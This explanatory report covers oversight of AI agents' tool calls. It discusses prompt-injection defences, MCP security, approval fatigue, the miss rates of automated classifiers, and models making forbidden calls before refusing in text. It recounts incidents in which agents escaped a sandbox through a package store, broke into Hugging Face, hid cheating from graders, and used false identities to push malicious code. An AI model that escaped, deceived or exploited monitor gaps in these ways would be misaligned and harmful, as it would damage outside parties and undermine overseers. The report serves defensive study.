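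Another method limits what a misled model can do. In AgentDojo's tool filter, the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any outside text, and the harness removes the rest. If the user asks only what is on tomorrow's calendar, the model keeps `read_calendar`, and the stranger's invitation can't make it send an email. The filter lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%. It doesn't help when the user's task requires the tools the attacker wants, which was true of 17% of the test cases. For example, moving the meeting and telling Anya requires `send_email`. The method also fails when the model can't know which tools it needs until it has seen a result.

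Even when a defence blocks the attacker's goal, the user's task may not get done. With any of these defences, GPT-4o lost 15% to 20% of its performance on users' tasks when an attack was present.

### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

A stricter design, used in CaMeL (2025), divides the work between two models. A planner receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never reads outside text. A second model reads that text but can't call tools, and returns only values such as a date or an address. The harness passes these values between the tools without showing them to the planner.

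For the meeting, the planner would write a short program that finds the event with Anya, changes its date and emails its attendee. The stranger's sentence can't add another call, because the planner never receives it. But the stranger can still supply a bad value. If the invitation is titled "Meeting with Anya" and lists the stranger's address as an attendee, the program may email that address.

To prevent this, the harness can record where each value came from and apply rules to it, which is called information-flow control. For example, a rule might block sending private data to an address from an invitation unless the address is already in the user's contacts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's FIDES as such a system. These rules block a forbidden call however convincing the injected text is, but they protect only against what they cover,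 and someone has to write them for each tool.

The separation also makes the agent less flexible. A planner that can't read Anya's email can't plan to do what she asks in it. Some attacks also don't need an extra call. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a hotel listing that contains an instruction to always recommend that hotel. The second model may obey it and return the hotel's name, and nothing in the plan looks wrong.

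### Valid permissions, wrong purpose

The stranger who sent the invitation has no access to the user's mail account, but the harness does. When the harness runs the injected call to `send_email`, the mail server receives valid credentials and sends the message. Security specialists call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone without its permissions induces it to misuse them. Authorisation can establish that the harness may send email for the user, but not that the user wanted this email.

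Narrow permissions still limit the damage. A harness that may only read the calendar can't delete meetings, whatever the model writes. MCP leaves much of this access control to developers. According to the NSA, authorisation is optional in the protocol, and many implementations don't check who is connecting. Those that do often fail to distinguish permission to read from permission to change or delete.

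MCP servers that use authorisation rely on bearer tokens, as defined in OAuth 2.1, a common standard for giving one application access to an account in another. Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it, so a stolen token is less dangerous if it expires soon or the service can cancel it. MCP only recommends that tokens expire, and it doesn't specify how to renew or revoke them or how to prevent their reuse.

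The NSA (2026) released its assessment on 20 May, two months before the revision that removed sessions from the protocol, so its warnings about stolen session IDs apply mainly to older software. More broadly, the NSA judges MCP's security to be "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". It supports this with individual cases, which are good evidence that such attacks are possible, but it gives no rates to show how common they are.

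The NSA recommends that organisations check every tool's output before passing it on, give each server only the access it needs, and record all calls with their arguments. It also recommends signing MCP messages. A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, but the calendar server would sign the stranger's invitation just as it would sign Anya's.

Two other recommendations address the dangerous combination directly. An organisation can route outgoing traffic through a proxy that permits only listed destinations. This works even if the model is completely misled, although it doesn't stop an email that goes through the approved mail server. An organisation can also separate tools for public information from tools for private data, but some useful tasks need both. For example, a model has to read the calendar and search the web to find a restaurant near tomorrow's meeting.

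## How well can people oversee actions taken through tools?

The harness runs every tool call, so it can log a call, refuse it or limit what it applies to. It can also hold an email until the user confirms it should go out, since valid credentials don't show that the user wanted to send it. People can therefore review each action in advance, which few managers can do with an employee. But reviewing every call is difficult because an agent may make hundreds an hour, most of them harmless.

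### Safeguards for the meeting example

The three calls in the meeting example differ in what a mistake would cost, so they need different safeguards:

| Call | Likely mistake | Suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| `read_calendar` | The model reads more of the calendar than it needs | Run it without asking, but only on the user's own calendar, and log it |
| `update_event` | It moves the wrong meeting, and the calendar notifies everyone invited | Ask first if the meeting has other attendees, and store the old time so the user can restore it |
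| `send_email` | The wrong Anya gets the message | Show the full address and text, and send only after approval |

Under these rules, the user gets two prompts for one short request. The harness could combine them. Once `read_calendar` has returned, the model has every value it needs to write both remaining calls together. The harness can then show the new time, the recipient and the draft on one screen. If the user agrees, the harness runs `update_event` first and sends the email only if the update succeeds.

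A harness can ask a person for approval less often if few tool calls have lasting consequences. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. Claude classified the calls because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If a harness asked for approval only for those, it would show about one prompt for every 125 calls.

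An email assistant would need far more prompts than that, since nearly half of the calls in the sample came from software engineering, where developers can usually undo a bad edit. The study also found that a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, which is an upper limit because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

### Permission lists and labels

A permission list states which calls the harness runs, which it refuses and which need approval. It works well for a narrow tool such as `read_calendar`. For a tool that runs any command, users tend to write rules that are too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands skip the approval prompt. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed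 any program in a language such as Python. The second rule is broader than it sounds, because a Python program can delete or upload files just as a shell command can.

A harness could also use the labels that MCP servers attach to their tools, for instance by running every "read-only" tool without asking the user for approval. These labels are reliable only if the server is trustworthy, because a malicious server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. Even an accurate label doesn't rule out harm, since a read-only web search still sends the user's words to someone else.

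A sensible harness therefore uses labels from an unknown server only to tighten its rules. It asks the user about a tool marked as destructive, but treats one marked as read-only like any unlabelled tool.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) proposes that every tool definition state whether the tool exposes personal data, whether its effects are reversible and what authorisation it needs. These labels would probably help harnesses more than models. The tool descriptions in its experiment already stated that the tools accessed sensitive data, and models called them anyway. Kovalenko and Redchych also found no measurable effect from showing models which functions were destructive.

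### How carefully do people approve calls?

Claude Code originally asked users to approve every command and every file change. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's August 2026 figure. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 of 100 commands if 97 were safe.

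In an experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

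The testers had little to lose, because they were working on someone else's code in an environment built for the study. People might check a command more carefully if it could delete their own work. The drop after 50 prompts fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests that are nearly always fine. Some of the drop may come from differences between testers, since those who click without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace the prompts with automated review.

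Users pay more attention when they see a whole plan. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests. Users probably reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another approach, but the rejections suggest that they read the plans. This supports using one combined screen instead of two separate prompts in the meeting example.

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupt Claude rises from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. It therefore advises against rules requiring a person to approve every action.

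Interruptions suit a coding job that runs for half an hour and leaves a record of every edit, but they are little use for an email, which is sent before the user can react. Users most often interrupted to add technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), so a higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean that users catch more dangerous actions.

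### Automated review

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model takes over most approvals. Edits inside the project folder and calls that can't change anything, such as file searches, run immediately. A classifier checks the rest in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags a call, it reasons at length before deciding.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decision, and text planted in a web page never reaches it. However, it also can't check a call against the tool results. In the meeting example, it would have the user's request and a call to move `ev_318`, but not the calendar entry that shows whether `ev_318` is the meeting with Anya.

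Anthropic tested each stage on three sets of calls:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage only (%) | Both stages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by employees' agents | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous calls allowed | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Dangerous calls allowed | 6.6 | 17 |

The second stage removes nearly all false alarms but lets more dangerous calls through. The 17% miss rate represents about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. An instruction to "let her know" about a meeting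 is similarly vague, since it might or might not cover an email to everyone invited.

The classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers than the testers did. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed only six that testers had refused. Adding human approval would have raised the number blocked to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%, leaving 110 that both missed.

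Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose the mode themselves, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they do in each.

Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most Claude apps. After three blocked calls in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The evidence supports dividing the work this way, because automated review outperforms a tired person on routine prompts, but nobody has shown that it outperforms an attentive person who sees only a few important ones.

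### Refusals in text and actions in tool calls

An overseer who reads only the model's answers may not notice a dangerous call. Cartagena and Teixeira tested whether a model that refuses a request in text also refrains from the matching tool call. They gave six models simulated tools from fields such as medicine, finance and law, and asked for data that each field's rules protect. Most requests used known tricks to get around a model's safety training. The system prompt contained either no extra instruction, an instruction to check that each call was authorised, or encouragement to use tools freely.

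The table shows how often each model made no forbidden call:

| Model | No extra instruction (%) | Told to check authorisation (%) | Encouraged to use tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

Claude's lead comes mostly from calling tools less often. With no extra instruction, it made no calls in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, each model avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

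The researchers then counted runs in which the model made a forbidden call but then gave a final answer that refused the request and revealed no personal data. This happened in 219 of about 4,500 runs even when the prompt told models to check authorisation. It was most common in GPT-5.2 when the prompt encouraged tool use. Under that prompt, 211 of the model's 266 refusals (79.3%) followed a forbidden call, compared with 7.2% for Claude.

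Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound. The calls came before the final answer, so a model may have looked up a record, identified it as confidential, and refused to share it. The simulated tools also returned all their data regardless of the request, and in four of the six fields any use of a data tool counted as forbidden. A refusal after a lookup can still keep a patient's record from the person who asked for it, but a refusal after the model has sent an email is too late to stop the email.

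Cartagena and Teixeira suspect that safety training mainly shapes a model's text and only partly carries over to its tool calls, but they didn't look inside the models to test this. Their results show that instructions can affect tool calls, since one added paragraph raised GPT-5.2's rate of safe runs from 31% to 73%.

The researchers also tested a layer of rules that blocked forbidden calls. It reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, but the models attempted forbidden calls as often as before. They conclude that such rules block forbidden calls without deterring models from attempting them. But their experiment could hardly have shown deterrence, because a model learned of the rules only when they blocked a call, and by then the run already counted as unsafe.

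In one run, Claude recognized a trick in the prompt but requested four secret credentials anyway, reasoning that the tools' access controls would determine whether the requests went through. The access controls blocked the calls that time. But nobody makes the check if a developer leaves it to the model because the model seems careful, and the model leaves it to the tool.

### Sandboxes and the Hugging Face intrusion

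A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a call can affect, whether or not anyone has judged the call to be safe. It suits programs that only need their own files, but not the meeting example, because the calendar and Anya's inbox are outside it. Each connection to an outside service adds another way out of the sandbox, and OpenAI's agents escaped through one in July 2026.

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit software flaws. The agents had a shell, Python, a browser and a tool for installing software packages. They had no direct internet access and got their packages from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that it uses in its products. In its August report on the incident, OpenAI describes how the agents got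 out:

- On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note in Artifactory to ask other agents for it. Others found the note and wrote their own, and the package store became a message board.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the network. Staff traced this to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.
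- On 5 July, after heavy use by agents had brought Artifactory down, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access. They rebuilt it and blocked the known flaws, and the tests resumed two days later.
- On 8 July, agents reached the internet through Artifactory again.
- Between 10 and 13 July, they found login credentials that people had left exposed online and used them to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, where they expected to find solutions to their tasks. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.
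- On 19 July, a new alert led OpenAI to investigate. The next day it connected its agents to the intrusion, which Hugging Face had made public on 16 July.

OpenAI had given the agents a tool to install packages, but the service behind it also let them store files and could fetch addresses on the internet. The agents didn't need to break in to write the first notes, because their ordinary credentials allowed it. The permission "may install packages" describes the tool's purpose, but the sandbox has to contain everything the service can do.

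The records of the Hugging Face intrusion were detailed but too long for anyone to check by hand as events happened. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events. The intrusion took about three days, and one person would need about 47 hours to read the events at ten seconds each.

Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved. There were 198 such unsolved tasks, or 22% of ExploitGym. OpenAI later had automated systems review the written reasoning and actions from millions of training and test runs. During training, agents had sometimes earned rewards by getting around broken or missing tools, and this had become more common. Some had also tried to alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. OpenAI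 found no case where these attempts changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. Records used for oversight need to be stored where the model can't change them.

OpenAI also tested whether its current safeguards would have helped. The system that reviews tool calls in Codex, its coding agent, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined. Its new monitor of models' reasoning would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI ran these tests knowing what had happened, and it doesn't report how many false alarms the systems would raise.

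An earlier alert might not have been enough either, since the run continued after the alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI now expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. On 25 July, the company also stopped all training and use of the research model that had caused most of the damage.

### Nineteen actions on the open internet

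The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different problem in the same month, with agents it had deliberately given internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a test in which seven models had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had also disabled the developers' filters against misuse. It later found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs.

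Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The cases weren't independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone or told it to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led agents to believe that the task had no solution within the rules, but other agents behaved this way when the prompt was correct. AISI can't say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

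No agent tried to break into AISI's other systems, but the sandbox did not stop the harmful actions, which all went through the internet access that AISI had allowed. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. It is now building one, and will require a specific reason for internet access in each test.

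The maintainer refused the code, but most of Anthropic's testers had failed to make a similar refusal. The maintainer was reviewing a single change to a familiar project, while the testers had approved dozens of routine commands for a project that wasn't theirs. One case is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that human review works best when requests are rare and the reviewer cares about the result.

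Both incidents happened in tests of hacking ability with safeguards switched off. They show how permitted tools can lead to harm and how slowly people may notice it, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the standard instructions and harness from Codex reduced the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its earlier level.

### When harmless calls add up

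Most of these safeguards judge one call at a time, but several calls that are each acceptable can cause harm together. Cartagena and Teixeira describe a model that looks up a list of patients and then a database of medicines. The model may have permission for both, but the combined results can reveal who has which illness. They cite work by Li and colleagues in which attacks made up of individually harmless calls succeeded more than 90% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira's own blocking rules checked each call separately and would have missed such attacks.

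Quantity matters as well, since a rule that allows one email may also allow 500. Small risks also accumulate over a long task. If each call has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, a task with 100 calls includes at least one irreversible action with a probability of

1 − 0.992<sup>100</sup> ≈ 55%

In reality such calls cluster in certain kinds of work, so many long tasks contain none and a few contain a lot of them.

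A harness can take the agent's earlier calls into account when deciding whether to ask for approval. It might require approval for the fourth email in a task, or for any outgoing message once the model has read private files. Claude Code's classifier receives the agent's earlier calls along with the current one, so it can detect a dangerous command assembled over several steps.

The company that provides the model often can't see an agent's full sequence of actions. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's agent into one session, so it may see 500 emails that seem unrelated. The customer's harness has the whole sequence, but even that isn't enough when agents cooperate, as they did at OpenAI, where one agent found a set of credentials and posted them for others to use. A reviewer who looked at only one of those runs could see a file written to a package store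 or a successful login, but not the whole break-in.

### Who answers for a call?

Suppose the email about the budget review goes to the wrong Anya. The user asked for the email, a model chose the address, a developer's harness ran the call, and a mail service delivered the message. People can reconstruct these steps from a good log, but the log alone isn't enough to determine who is responsible.

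A reasonable rule is to blame whoever could most easily have prevented the mistake. If the approval screen showed the full address and the user clicked "send", the user is mainly responsible. If the screen showed only "Email Anya?", the developer is responsible for leaving out the address the user needed to check. If a server labelled a tool read-only and the tool sent the email, the server's operator is to blame. The model's provider shares the blame if it knew that the model often filled in missing addresses and didn't warn developers.

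A person's approval of an action is weak evidence that they are responsible for it when the system's design makes careful review unlikely. If people stop about one in 20 dangerous commands after their first 50 prompts, a developer who adds another prompt is mostly shifting blame to the user.

The law is less clear. Hugging Face had reported the July intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew where it came from. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The Record expected the case to raise questions about liability. No person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI had chosen the task, switched off the safeguards and left the run going after the first alert.

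No one can be held accountable for a tool call until someone finds out whose agent made it. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not which company's agent it was. Hugging Face and OpenAI made the connection four days later, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of them after the attack. Inside OpenAI, many of the agents had shared one credential for Artifactory, so the credential alone didn't show which agent had made a call. A developer can avoid this by giving each agent its own credential and recording which user started the task and who approved each call.
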